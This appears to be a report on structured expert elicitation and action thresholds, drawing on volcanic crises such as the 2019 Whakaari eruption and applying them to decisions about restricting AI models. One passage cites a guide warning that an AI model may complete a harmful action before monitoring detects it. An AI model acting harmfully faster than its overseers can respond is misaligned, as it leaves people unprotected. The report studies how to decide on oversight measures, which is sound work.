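Averaging the experts' percentiles can give absurd results, although it is simpler and many analysts do it. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert who is 90% sure that a value is between 0 and 1 and another who is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging their percentiles gives an equally narrow range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Averaging their probabilities gives a wide distribution that covers both views.

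### Do the weights improve the answers?

Experts usually state their uncertainty poorly. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined 453 experts from 45 studies and found that 75% had calibration scores below 0.05. Pooling experts' answers helps a great deal, whatever the weights. Hanea and Nane scored 222 pooled answers, a third of them equally weighted, from 74 studies, and only 6.7% scored below 0.05. The value of the Classical Model therefore depends on how much it improves on a plain average.

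Colson and Cooke found that performance weights, which are based on the two scores, beat equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of 33 panels. This is a weak test, since the organisers had chosen the weights to do well on those same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier comparisons for this reason, and also for judging the method by its own score.

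The answers to the target questions rarely become known, so researchers use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. The first attempts gave mixed results. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, left out one question at a time and found that performance weights gave better forecasts in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

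Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is an unfair test of performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight. If an analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert looks better on the remaining nine tosses, so the weighted forecast leans towards heads. The analyst then tests that forecast on the missing tail. Leaving out a head makes the forecast lean towards tails, so it leans the wrong way in every test.

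They therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). They used 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, leaving out Montserrat because the same experts had taken part repeatedly. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. On average, the product of calibration and informativeness was 1.44 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights.

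Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 panels, and the average ratio rose to 1.63. The gain came entirely from narrower ranges, as average calibration was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated source would average. Cooke and colleagues think the narrower ranges justify the lower calibration, because doubling the informativeness score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. An official who mainly fears being surprised might prefer the wider ranges.

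They also checked how close the medians were to the truth. The common practice of averaging everyone's best guesses had a typical error 1.46 times that of an equally weighted pool of full distributions, and 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling the resulting distributions, which requires no seed questions. Weighting experts by performance reduced the error by about another 12%.

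Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill or some were just lucky. For each of the 49 panels, they shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the differences were only luck, about half of the real panels should have had an average calibration score above the median of their shuffled versions. But 42 did, which would happen by chance about twice in 10 million times. Some experts are clearly better than others across a set of similar questions. However, Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

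This is better evidence than most elicitation methods have. But much of it comes from the method's inventor and his co-authors, and the main comparison uses the method's own score. Calleo adds a newer concern about related seed questions. In one study, eight of the seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. If violence unexpectedly rose everywhere that year, even a well-calibrated expert could miss all eight for the same reason. If researchers split such questions at random, both halves contain the same surprise, so the test partly rewards whoever happened to be right about 2016. Calleo recommends keeping related questions in the same half. Until someone repeats the large comparisons this way, the ratios of 1.44 and 1.63 may be somewhat too high.

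### Too few seed questions

Most studies use about ten seed questions because experts have limited time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

Williams and colleagues' own study shows how fragile the weights can be. They asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten seed questions before a clinical trial. One expert scored so badly that they fell below the cut-off and got no weight. But nearly all of this expert's unusual answers were on four questions that asked for a number of people out of 100,000 rather than a percentage. Without those four questions, this expert would have had the largest weight of the three, at 45%. A mistake in using one scale could therefore determine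 whether an expert's judgments are included.

Large studies have this problem too. In an elicitation on melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights after leaving out each possible set of three questions in turn. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

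Ten questions are often enough to detect large differences, such as that between A and B, and the usual defence of the method is that it needs to detect only those. That would justify ignoring small differences in the scores, but the formula uses them too. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or longer. Colson and Cooke found no relation between the number of questions and the size of the advantage in their 33 panels, most of which used 10 or more. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested language models in place of human experts and found that going from five seed questions per subject to 50 raised the accuracy of the combined answers only from 85.85% to 87.42%.

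Adding more questions can make well-calibrated experts more likely to score poorly if the questions are closely related. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, about 25% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with 20 questions and 68% did with 100, when only 5% should have. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much evidence as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, though the estimates depend on how one defines "related". Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing questions on varied topics.

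### Seed questions unlike the target questions

Weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target questions, which nobody can check directly. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts estimated single quantities and also judged how strongly quantities depended on one another. Experts who did better at one task tended to do worse at the other.

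Good seed questions can also be hard to find. *Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting* describes a workshop in which 11 experts estimated probabilities for a model of Whakaari, or White Island, a volcano in New Zealand. They had to estimate, for example, how likely certain earthquakes are if an eruption follows. The organisers found it difficult to match such questions with seed questions and lacked the resources to develop any, so they gave every expert equal weight. Seed questions would probably be at least as hard to find for a new kind of danger from an AI model, because there are few past cases to ask about.

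Defenders of the method reply that organisers can choose seed questions from the same field and in the same format as the target questions, and that the shuffling test found lasting differences between experts. The test shows that skill carries over from one seed question to another, but it can't show that skill carries over to target questions about something unprecedented, which are often the most important ones.

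### Experts who lose all their weight

The chosen cut-off often excludes nearly all the experts. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the best-scoring combination used only one expert's answers, which seems to defeat the purpose of asking a group.

Cooke responds that experts given zero weight are not "rejected", because the remaining experts have already captured their input. Hanea and Nane similarly write that "weight zero does not mean value zero". Every expert's answers help to set the range of plausible values, and organisers can recalculate the result leaving out one expert at a time to see how much it depends on each. This is convincing when the experts who keep their weight hold similar views to those who lose it, but not when the only expert who expects a disaster has no weight, because the pooled answer then contains almost nothing of that view.

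A simpler solution may be to keep the weights and drop the cut-off. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts and tested the pooled answers on new questions, using a measure of error that is not part of the Classical Model. With the cut-off, one or two experts had nearly all the weight, and the error was between 6% lower and 1% higher than with equal weights. Without it, the error was 13% to 19% lower. These experts were simulated, but weights without a cut-off were also among the best two methods when Cooke and colleagues compared how close the medians from real panels were to the truth. Organisers would lose the formal guarantee that experts do best in the long run by answering honestly, but that guarantee means little with only ten or 15 questions.

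### Other ways to handle disagreement

The main alternatives to the Classical Model differ mostly in how they handle disagreement between experts. Equal weighting keeps the disagreement in the result, so the pooled distribution becomes wide or has two peaks. In the motor neurone study, experts estimated how often a new test would detect the disease in one group of patients. The equally weighted distribution gave high probability to values near 80% and 100%, but low probability to 90%. Williams and colleagues point out that this makes little sense as one person's belief. But it does show decision-makers that the experts hold rival views, which a single average would hide. Performance weighting can also preserve two peaks, but only if experts supporting each peak have scored well.

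The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, is meant to reduce disagreement without a meeting. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate. However, experts may move towards the middle just because it is the middle, and without a discussion they may never learn why others disagreed. Aspinall mainly objects that in early versions experts gave only a single best guess, which doesn't show officials how uncertain the experts are. Organisers can fix this by asking for ranges.

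In the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), experts first make private estimates. They then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the reasons for the differences, and make a second private estimate. The organisers average the second set, usually with equal weights. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. Experts don't have to agree, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be real. The second round of answers on Montserrat had much the same purpose.

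The Sheffield method, also known as SHELF, asks the group for one distribution. Experts first give their own judgments, then look at everyone's and discuss them with a facilitator. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe. Discussion can resolve disagreements. In the motor neurone study, the expert who had given unusual answers to the questions about 100,000 people moved closer to the others after the discussion. But the group's distributions tended to be narrower than those from either kind of averaging, and Williams and colleagues could not tell whether the experts had learned something or had made one another overconfident.

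Williams and colleagues compared three of these approaches on their ten seed questions. The Classical Model's medians were closest to the truth. The Sheffield method did best on two measures that also took account of the stated uncertainty, and equal weighting was close to the Classical Model on both. All three approaches did better on these two measures than any single expert. Three experts and ten questions are too few to establish which method is best. The experts had also answered the same questions alone before the Sheffield discussion, so some of that method's advantage may have come from the second try. The IDEA protocol also gives experts a second try, but doesn't require them to agree.

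## How fast can a group of experts give a usable judgment?

Seed questions, discussion and a second round of answers all take time, and in a crisis there may be only a few hours. Experts can answer quickly. In a 2021 exercise about an imaginary eruption on the French island of La Réunion, 28 experts answered three questions every 20 minutes. But someone also has to call the group together, write the questions, combine the answers and get the result to the people in danger. These steps caused most of the delay in the exercise. They also mattered more than the answering in a real crisis at Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in December 2019.

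### An exercise against the clock

Piton de la Fournaise, the active volcano on La Réunion, erupts about twice a year. Between 1979, when the local observatory opened, and April 2021, it erupted 81 times inside a large uninhabited basin near its summit and only twice outside it. The observatory's staff therefore knew ordinary eruptions very well but had almost no experience of one near people's homes. *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (Tadini, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise about this rarer kind of eruption. In the scenario, lava broke out just uphill of La Plaine des Palmistes, a district of about 6,000 people, and ran towards the coast across two main roads.

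The pandemic prevented a meeting on the island, so the experts joined a video call from nine countries on April 13, 2021. Thirty-one started and 28 finished. The other three dropped out because of connection problems or real emergencies. Twenty of the 28 were university researchers, including five doctoral students, and four worked at volcano observatories. Three were civil protection officers, who plan for and manage emergencies, and one was a retired journalist who had covered the volcano for more than 30 years. Only nine had taken part in an expert elicitation before. The experts had all spent the previous day listening to presentations about the volcano and the island's emergency plans.

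The experts first had 45 minutes to answer 16 seed questions, so that the organisers could score them with the Classical Model. The organisers then sent four bulletins in the observatory's usual format, each with three target questions. The experts had 20 minutes to read each bulletin and email their answers. They could not look anything up or discuss the questions, and they had no break between rounds.

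The four bulletins covered a little more than a day of the imaginary crisis:

| Bulletin | What had happened | What the experts estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earthquakes and swelling ground under the district, after a week of deeper unrest | Chance of no eruption within a week; chance of an eruption within six hours; chance of lava emerging near the summit |
| 2, seven hours later | Lava had broken out in the district | Length of the crack; rate of flow; duration of the eruption |
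| 3, six hours after that | Scientists had made their first observations on the ground | When lava would cross the town; how wide the flow would be near two schools; how far the vent would throw rocks |
| 4, a day into the eruption | Lava was still advancing | How much longer the eruption would last; chance of lava reaching the sea; when it would reach a district further downhill |

The experts worked for just over two hours, including the seed questions. If the organisers had scored the experts beforehand, officials could have waited just 20 minutes after the first bulletin for 28 sets of answers about the danger of an eruption.

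### Eighteen hours of processing

Five analysts then took 18 hours to process the answers, and the group saw the results two days after the exercise. In a real crisis, the first results would have been useless because they covered the chance of an eruption within six hours. In the imaginary crisis, lava was already flowing by the seventh hour.

Much of this delay seems easy to remove. The experts had filled in forms designed for in-person meetings. Tadini and colleagues think an online form connected directly to the software could cut the wait to "a few tens of minutes". They did not test this, but it is plausible because the calculations themselves are quick.

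Some of the analysts' work, though, required judgment that better software would not have replaced. The answers to one seed question were so scattered that the analysts dropped it, which improved the group's scores considerably. The Classical Model's usual procedure for choosing a cut-off would then have given weight to only two of the 28 experts. The analysts thought this was too few for such an uncertain problem, so they chose a much lower cut-off, which kept eight. Both decisions are common in elicitations and seem reasonable, but the analysts made them after seeing the experts' answers. In a real crisis, anyone who disliked the result could accuse them of adjusting the method to get it. Organisers could save time and avoid some of this suspicion by setting the cut-off and the rules for dropping a question in advance.

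Even a result within an hour could come too late at Piton de la Fournaise. Tadini and colleagues list its eruptions from 1998 to 2007 and, for 27 of them, the time between the first earthquakes and the eruption. Half of the 27 began within 64 minutes, and 22 within about five and a half hours. In most of these cases, the observatory could hardly have held an elicitation after the first earthquakes. There might be more warning before an eruption outside the basin, as in the exercise, where a week of deeper unrest came first. The organisers could then ask the experts during that week rather than waiting for the final earthquakes.

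### Two opinions and one median

The question about an eruption within six hours divided the group. Scientists from universities and observatories clustered near 90%, while the civil protection group clustered near 20%. The pooled distribution had two peaks and a median of 41%, with a range from 6.4% to 90%. (In their discussion, Tadini and colleagues give the median as 62%. That fits badly with their figure of 44% for no eruption within a week, because the two add up to more than 100%.)

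An official who received only the median would have prepared for a probability that neither group thought most likely. The official would also not have known that the people who manage evacuations thought an eruption much less likely than the people who study volcanoes did. Tadini and colleagues suggest that the groups may think about risk differently, or that they may turn words into numbers differently, since one person may call an event "likely" at 40% and another only at 85%. They recommend clarifying such questions and asking them again. If the gap remains, the organisers should tell decision-makers about it.

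The civil protection group had only four members, including the journalist, so this is weak evidence about civil protection officers in general. Equal weights would have given the group a seventh of the total, but it had much more influence because members of the group had done well on the seed questions. But 14 of the 16 seed questions were about the island's terrain, its population and past eruptions, and someone who estimates those well may not be good at judging whether magma is about to reach the surface.

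### Did the time limit make the answers worse?

The exercise can't show whether 20 minutes was too short. Nobody answered the same questions with more time, and the eruption was imaginary, so there were no true answers to compare with the experts' estimates.

Some of the experts did misunderstand things. After the second bulletin, one of them asked whether a map of the ground tremor was wrong, because the centre of the tremor lay outside it. The map was correct, but it covered only the area where eruptions usually happen, and this one was somewhere else. The expert was apparently still expecting an ordinary eruption. More time might have helped, but 40 years of ordinary eruptions would probably have influenced the local experts however long they had.

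A day into the imaginary eruption, the experts' published median estimate was that lava would reach the district further downhill 19 hours after the eruption started, a time that had already passed. Either Tadini and colleagues mislabelled the result or many of the experts counted from the bulletin instead of from the start of the eruption. A facilitator could have cleared this up quickly if the experts had been able to talk.

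The format's main drawback was probably the lack of discussion. The organisers had discouraged it to avoid bias, but staff from volcano observatories said afterwards that they had felt "isolated". Normally they would have asked a colleague who specialised in earthquakes, for example, what a signal meant before giving an opinion. The scientists on Montserrat had been able to discuss the evidence before giving their judgments. Tadini and colleagues recommend putting experts into small mixed groups in separate online rooms during a real crisis. This would make each round longer, but the extra time would probably have been justified for the question about the next six hours.

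### Preparing before a crisis

The organisers spent 12 months preparing the target questions. The pandemic caused some of the delay, because for a long time they did not know who would take part. But precise questions are also hard to write. About half of the experts misread one of the three warm-up questions, which were about how sure an expert needs to be before giving a plain answer.

Tadini and colleagues therefore recommend doing most of the work while the volcano is quiet. An observatory would keep a list of experts, including one or two who don't know the volcano well and can offer an outside view. It would give them seed questions once or twice a year and store their scores. Scientists and officials would together draft the target questions about where and when an eruption might happen and what it might do, and everyone would practise.

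A group prepared this way could start on the target questions as soon as it met. One 20-minute round would fit into the half-hour that OpenAI's staff have to check an urgent alert, but only if the company had already chosen the experts, written the questions and tested the software.

However, stored scores are useful only if the right people are available. When Tadini and colleagues recalculated the results without the two experts who had scored best, the pooled distributions changed shape. Prepared questions work best for dangers that someone has foreseen. Almost any eruption raises the same questions about place, time and size, but questions about a kind of accident that has never happened would be harder to draft.

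Tadini and colleagues conclude that in a crisis "almost any quick elicitation is better than none". This may be true, but their exercise does not test it, because they did not compare the elicitation with an ordinary discussion among the same people.

### The vote at Whakaari

Whakaari, or White Island, lies 48 kilometres off the coast of New Zealand's North Island, and more than 10,000 tourists used to visit it each year. GNS Science, a state research institute, monitors it. The institute's volcanologists vote on the alert level, which runs from zero to five, and separately hold an expert elicitation on the probability of an eruption. The elicitation is much simpler than the Classical Model. Each member of the monitoring team gives an estimate, all estimates have equal weight, and the institute reports a range that normally runs from the median to the 84th percentile. The range therefore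 starts at the middle expert's estimate and leaves out the more optimistic half of the group.

On November 18, 2019, the institute raised the alert level from one to two, meaning "moderate to heightened volcanic unrest". On December 2 the experts put the chance of an eruption at 8–14% over the next four weeks, or about 0.3–0.5% per day. Deligne (2019) confirms in a GNS Science update, *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*, that this was the last such judgment before the eruption.

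The monitoring group met again on December 9. According to 1News' *Court docs reveal alert level vote on day of Whakaari eruption*, its members voted to keep the alert level at two. Somebody drafted a bulletin, but the institute had not sent it when the volcano erupted at 2:11pm with 47 people on the island. 1News does not give the time of the meeting, so it is unclear how long the draft had gone unsent.

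Sending the bulletin sooner would probably have made little difference. It would have announced the same alert level as before, and the NZ Herald reported that the company running most of the tours considered it safe to visit at level two. Geoff Kilgour, a volcanologist at GNS Science, told the newspaper that no government agency had the power to stop people from visiting the island.

The more important delay was that nobody had produced a new probability for a week. The institute usually held a new elicitation when the alert level changed or the previous forecast ran out, and neither had happened. But about 16 hours before the eruption there was a strong burst of tremor, which researchers later identified as a possible warning sign. It might not have alarmed the experts at the time. Walton reported that Gillian Jolly of GNS Science later told a court that activity had increased in the days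 before the eruption but that nobody could have predicted it. Still, if experts reassess the risk only when the alert level changes, they can miss a change in the danger. A separate rule could help, such as holding a new elicitation after any unusual burst of tremor.

The institute had been more careful with its own employees. Its scientists' knowledge of the danger had led it to keep staff more than 520 metres from the vent unless they had special permission. Tour groups did not have the same protection, and a webcam showed them near the edge of the crater in the minutes before the eruption.

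### A new probability every day

On December 10, with no further eruption, the scientists estimated that another one within 24 hours was about as likely as not, according to Rotorua Now's *Equal chance of another eruption at White Island*. From December 11 they met every day to estimate the chance of an eruption within 24 hours that would affect the area beyond the vent. Their published updates, which begin with Miller (2019), in *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*, usually give both the time of the judgment and the time of publication:

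| Date | Judged | Published | Delay | Chance within 24 hours | Update by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 11 | 11:00am | 4:50pm | 5 h 50 min | 40–60% | Miller |
| December 12 | 10:00am | 1:45pm | 3 h 45 min | 50–60% | Deligne |
| December 14 | 11:00am | 12:25pm | 1 h 25 min | 35–50% | Deligne |
| December 16 | 11:50am | 3:00pm | 3 h 10 min | 30–40% | Deligne |
| December 18 | 11:00am | 1:00pm | 2 h | 20–40% | Deligne |

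These forecasts took much less time than the exercise on La Réunion. The experts already worked together and answered the same question each day, and nobody had to calculate weights. They probably lost little accuracy by skipping the weights, judging by the comparisons between equal and performance weights. But the institute published less about the experts' uncertainty than the organisers on La Réunion did.

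The delay in publishing still mattered. Almost a quarter of the 24 hours covered by the first forecast had passed by the time it appeared, and Miller added that tremor had increased since the experts made their judgment. The emergency services may have heard the forecast sooner. The institute published it ten minutes before a press conference, probably deliberately.

No second eruption came. By January 6 the estimate had fallen to 1–2% for any 24 hours, as Deligne (2020) reports. Were the earlier forecasts too high? The institute also published a forecast of 30–45% on December 15, according to GeoNet (2019), its public monitoring service. Taking the lower figure for each of these six days, and treating the days as independent, the chance of getting through all six without an eruption would be

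0.60 × 0.50 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. This suggests that the experts overestimated the danger, but the days were not really independent. Each forecast partly reflected the same doubt about what the magma under the vent would do. If the magma was going to release its gas harmlessly, every day would pass quietly, so six quiet days are less surprising than the calculation implies. The experts also lowered their estimates as the quiet days passed, as they should have. Deligne acknowledged on December 18 that the figures might seem high, and explained that several processes could cause an eruption and that all of them were hard to forecast. A single quiet fortnight cannot settle whether the experts were too cautious.

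### An alert level that fell while the danger stayed high

At 10:20am on December 12, GNS Science lowered the alert level from three to two because the volcano was no longer erupting. In the same bulletin, *Whakaari/White Island eruption*, Kilgour (2019) described tremor at "very high levels" and called the situation "highly volatile". At 10:00am, his colleagues had begun the review in which they put the chance of an eruption within 24 hours at 50–60%.

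The scientists followed their own system correctly, since New Zealand's alert levels describe current activity. In Scoop's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019), Kilgour stressed that the alert level is "not a forecasting tool". But the level was two both in early December, when the daily chance of an eruption was about 0.3–0.5%, and ten days later, when the chance was more than 100 times as high. A tour company that used the alert level to decide whether a visit was safe would have treated both days alike.

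People will probably use the alert level to judge the risk anyway, because it is simple and public. Publishing the probability next to the alert level every time would have been safer, and the institute came close to doing this after the eruption. Otherwise, even if a group of experts gives a good judgment in time, the people at risk may act on a different number.

### Recovering the bodies

Eight bodies were still on the island after the rescue, and the police had to decide when to send people to recover them. In New Zealand Police's *Whakaari / White Island volcanic eruption* (2019), Deputy Commissioner John Tims said on the evening of December 11 that, based on the institute's advice, it was too dangerous to return. He said the police would go once they were confident they could manage the risks. Early on December 13, a team of eight from the Defence Force landed.

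The forecast of December 12 was slightly worse than the one before it, and on the day of the recovery scientists still put the chance of an eruption within 24 hours at about even, according to *White Island eruption* (Moodie, 2019). The main change was in the recovery plan. The police had wanted to work slowly and preserve evidence that would help identify the victims. They now chose a quicker mission, which reduced the team's chance of being on the island during an eruption. The NZ Herald explained that a team in a hurry might miss some of that evidence.

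Other factors affected the timing. Reuters' *New Zealand military team lands on volcano for risky recovery mission* describes growing pressure from the victims' families and the local community. TribLive's *New Zealand planning retrieval of bodies on volcanic island* reports that the weather forecast seemed to be part of the reason for hurrying.

GNS Science gave the police its probabilities and a map of the risk, which it updated daily. A red zone on the map marked the area around the crater where the institute would not send its own staff. The institute left the decision to the police. "Police make their own decisions," the volcanologist Graham Leonard said in Newshub's *'No-go zone'* (2019). This is the same division between advice and decision as on Montserrat, but it worked within days rather than months. Brook records in *Whakaari White Island the recovery DVI teams* that a volcanologist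 also joined the navy ship supporting the mission, so the commander could get advice without waiting for the next update.

The team recovered six bodies. Its members were exhausted after carrying equipment through deep, toxic mud for 90 minutes, and they had to rest before finishing. Two days later, eight police staff searched for the last two victims. They were limited to 75 minutes on the island and found neither.

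The people involved later gave different accounts of the most important number. *Whakaari erupts*, the New Zealand Defence Force's (NZDF) account, says the mission could go ahead only if there was "a 6 percent or less chance of death" at the site if the volcano erupted in a three-hour window. Moodie quotes Defence Force colonel Rian McKinstry, who gave 6% as the chance of an eruption in any three hours. The leader of the recovery team told the NZ Herald that they had been warned of a 50–60% chance of an eruption during the mission.

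These are three different risks. The scientists' forecasts were for 24 hours, and a shorter period has a lower probability. If an eruption is equally likely at any time of day, the conversion is

p₃ = 1 − (1 − p₂₄)^(1/8)

where p₂₄ is the chance of an eruption within 24 hours and p₃ is the chance within three, because a day contains eight periods of three hours. A daily chance of 40% becomes about 6%, one of 50% becomes about 8%, and one of 60% becomes about 11%. McKinstry's 6% therefore matches the bottom of the 40–60% range that the Defence Force quotes, and the even chance reported that day would have been above it. If the team leader remembered correctly, the people on the island believed that an eruption during a three-hour mission was five or six times as likely as the forecast implied.

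It is unclear whether the planners confused these figures at the time or people only mixed them up in later accounts. Either way, people can quickly lose track of what a probability refers to as it passes between organisations. The scientists could have reduced the risk of confusion by telling the police the probability of an eruption during the planned length of the mission, as well as for the whole day.

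The official review, *Whakaari/White Island Volcanic Eruption Response* (Hosie, Pettigrew and Bibby, 2020), found similar problems across the response. It grouped comments from 25 agencies into 19 findings, of which eight concerned unclear roles and responsibilities and six concerned the flow of information. The national emergency agency was eight days old when the volcano erupted, and a committee set up to give scientific advice to the emergency services was working on its first emergency. Hosie and colleagues recommend shared reporting templates, so that everyone receives complete information, and practice exercises that make clear which agency is in charge.

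## How likely must the danger be before acting?

The planners who sent a team to recover the bodies from Whakaari used a limit of 6%, although people later disagreed about what the 6% measured. Without a limit, a probability isn't enough to decide whether to act. People usually set one by comparing the losses that acting would cause with the losses it could prevent. This gives an action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting leads to smaller losses, on average, than waiting.

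### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a fruit grower can pay $200 to protect her orchard from frost for one night. If she doesn't pay and frost comes, she loses $4,000 of fruit. Call the cost of acting C, the loss L and the probability of frost P. Protecting the orchard costs C every time. Doing nothing costs L if frost comes and nothing if it doesn't, so its average cost is P × L. Protecting is cheaper on average when C is less than P × L, or

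P > C / L

If a grower can spend $200 to protect her orchard from a $4,000 frost loss, she should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5% (200/4,000). Over 100 nights with a 10% chance of frost, protecting the orchard every night would cost $20,000, and doing nothing would cost about $40,000. She should therefore pay for protection on many nights when she doesn't expect frost.

Many actions prevent only part of the loss. If acting saves a fraction e of it, the grower pays C and still loses (1 − e) × L when frost comes. Acting is cheaper when C + P(1 − e)L is less than PL, which simplifies to

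P > C / (eL)

If her heaters save only half the fruit, the threshold doubles to 10%. If they would save less than they cost to run, she shouldn't use them even when frost is certain.

Stopping an AI model often prevents only part of the loss. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, warns that a model may finish a harmful action before the monitoring system detects it, and that stopping the model doesn't undo the action. Slow detection therefore weakens the case for stopping the model, unless more harm is to come.

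The rule also assumes that only the average matters. A company or country facing a loss it couldn't recover from might reasonably act at a lower probability.

### Thresholds for evacuating a city

Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, applied the rule to evacuations. His threshold is

C / L = (R / V) / E

R is the average economic loss per evacuee, V is the amount the authorities would pay to save one life, and E is the fraction of the people at risk whose lives the evacuation would save if the volcano erupted. The number of people cancels out, so a village and a city can have the same threshold.

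Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, calculated the threshold for Vesuvius, near Naples. They assumed that an unnecessary evacuation would last three months and cost about €8,000 per person in lost economic output. To estimate V, they used a scheme that offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 per person, to move away from the volcano for good. They put a resident's chance of dying in an eruption over the next 40 years at about 1%, so the authorities were in effect offering about €860,000 per life saved. Marzocchi and Woo rounded this down to €800,000, which makes R/V 0.01. Simulations suggested that a pyroclastic flow would cover 10–20% of the surrounding area, and some people would not leave in time, so they set E at 0.1. The threshold is therefore 0.01/0.1, or 10%.

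They used a different threshold for Campi Flegrei, a wide volcanic area near Naples where an eruption could start in many places. They divided the area into squares one kilometre across and applied the threshold to the probability that a pyroclastic flow would reach each square. Nearly everyone in a square that a flow reached would owe their life to an evacuation, so E is about 1 and the threshold is 1%. The two thresholds are consistent, because a 10% chance of an eruption that would kill a tenth of the residents gives each resident a 1% chance of dying. But an official who applied the 1% threshold to the probability of an eruption would evacuate far too readily.

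Wild et al. (2023) calculated thresholds for Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, which stands on a volcanic field. They assumed that 65% of people would wait for an official order before leaving, and varied the length of the evacuation and the value of a life:

| Value of a life | Three-month evacuation | One-month evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million | 0.83% | 0.28% |
| NZ$1.8 million | 2.05% | 0.68% |

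The highest threshold is more than seven times the lowest, although the volcano is the same in each case. Officials could disagree about whether to evacuate a suburb even if volcanologists agreed completely on the danger to it.

The rule has other weaknesses. Nobody knows in advance how long an evacuation will last, and some of its harms are hard to value in money. Wild et al. mention the stress of displacement and a measles outbreak in an evacuation centre after the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines. Evacuations can also become less effective as they go on. *Livelihoods, wellbeing and the risk to life during volcanic eruptions* examined eruptions from 1986 to 2015 and found that 63% of the deaths directly caused by volcanoes came after the first week of activity. More than 44% of those later deaths involved people who had gone back into a danger zone.

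The probability estimate may be unreliable. More than 3 million people live within 20 kilometres of a possible eruption near Naples, but *The volcanoes of Naples* (De Natale, Troise and Somma, 2020) describes eruption forecasting there as very uncertain. There is also little evidence that the rule works. The volcanic studies reviewed by Wild et al. applied it to past events or future planning, so they don't show how officials would use it during a crisis.

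### Five experts and a 1% threshold

The rule needs a single probability, and experts rarely agree on one. Suppose that restricting an AI model would cost $30 million and would prevent a loss of $3 billion if the model is dangerous. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example. The threshold is 30/3,000, or 1%. Five experts put the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%. The developer could pool their answers in at least three ways:

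| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Average loss without the restriction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.3% | $130 million | Restrict |
| Median | 0.5% | $15 million | Don't restrict |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.66% | $20 million | Don't restrict |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. To get the geometric mean, the developer multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

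Whether the developer restricts the model therefore depends on how much influence the pooling rule gives the one alarmed expert. Her answer contributes 4 of the 4.3 percentage points in the mean. With five experts and a threshold of 1%, any answer above 5% pushes the mean above the threshold, even if the other four experts say zero. An expert who knows this could exaggerate to get the result she wants. The median has the opposite problem, because it would still be 0.5% if the alarmed expert said 99%.

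With the geometric mean, she would have to say about 67% to trigger the restriction. But this rule gives a lot of influence to anyone extremely confident that the model is safe. If one of the least worried experts said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pooled figure would fall from 0.66% to 0.17%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

The mean fits the cost-loss rule best if the developer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right about the danger, because the average loss is then the mean probability times L. It fits less well if the expert who answered 20% misread the question. The Classical Model uses a weighted mean. If the other four experts shared the remaining weight equally, the expert who answered 20% would need only about 3% of the total weight to push the result above 1%. If her score fell below the cut-off, she would get no weight and the result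 would be 0.43%.

A formula cannot show the developer whether she has noticed something the others missed, so somebody has to ask her and then let the others answer again.

She may also be less unusual than she looks. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened. Volcanologists may feel the same pressure. *Scientists' views about lay perceptions of volcanic hazard and risk*, a survey of 95 volcanologists, argues that worry about the public's reaction probably affects when they issue warnings. If the four calmer experts had the same worry, their numbers may be too low. Private, anonymous answers would reduce this problem.

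### Pausing to find out

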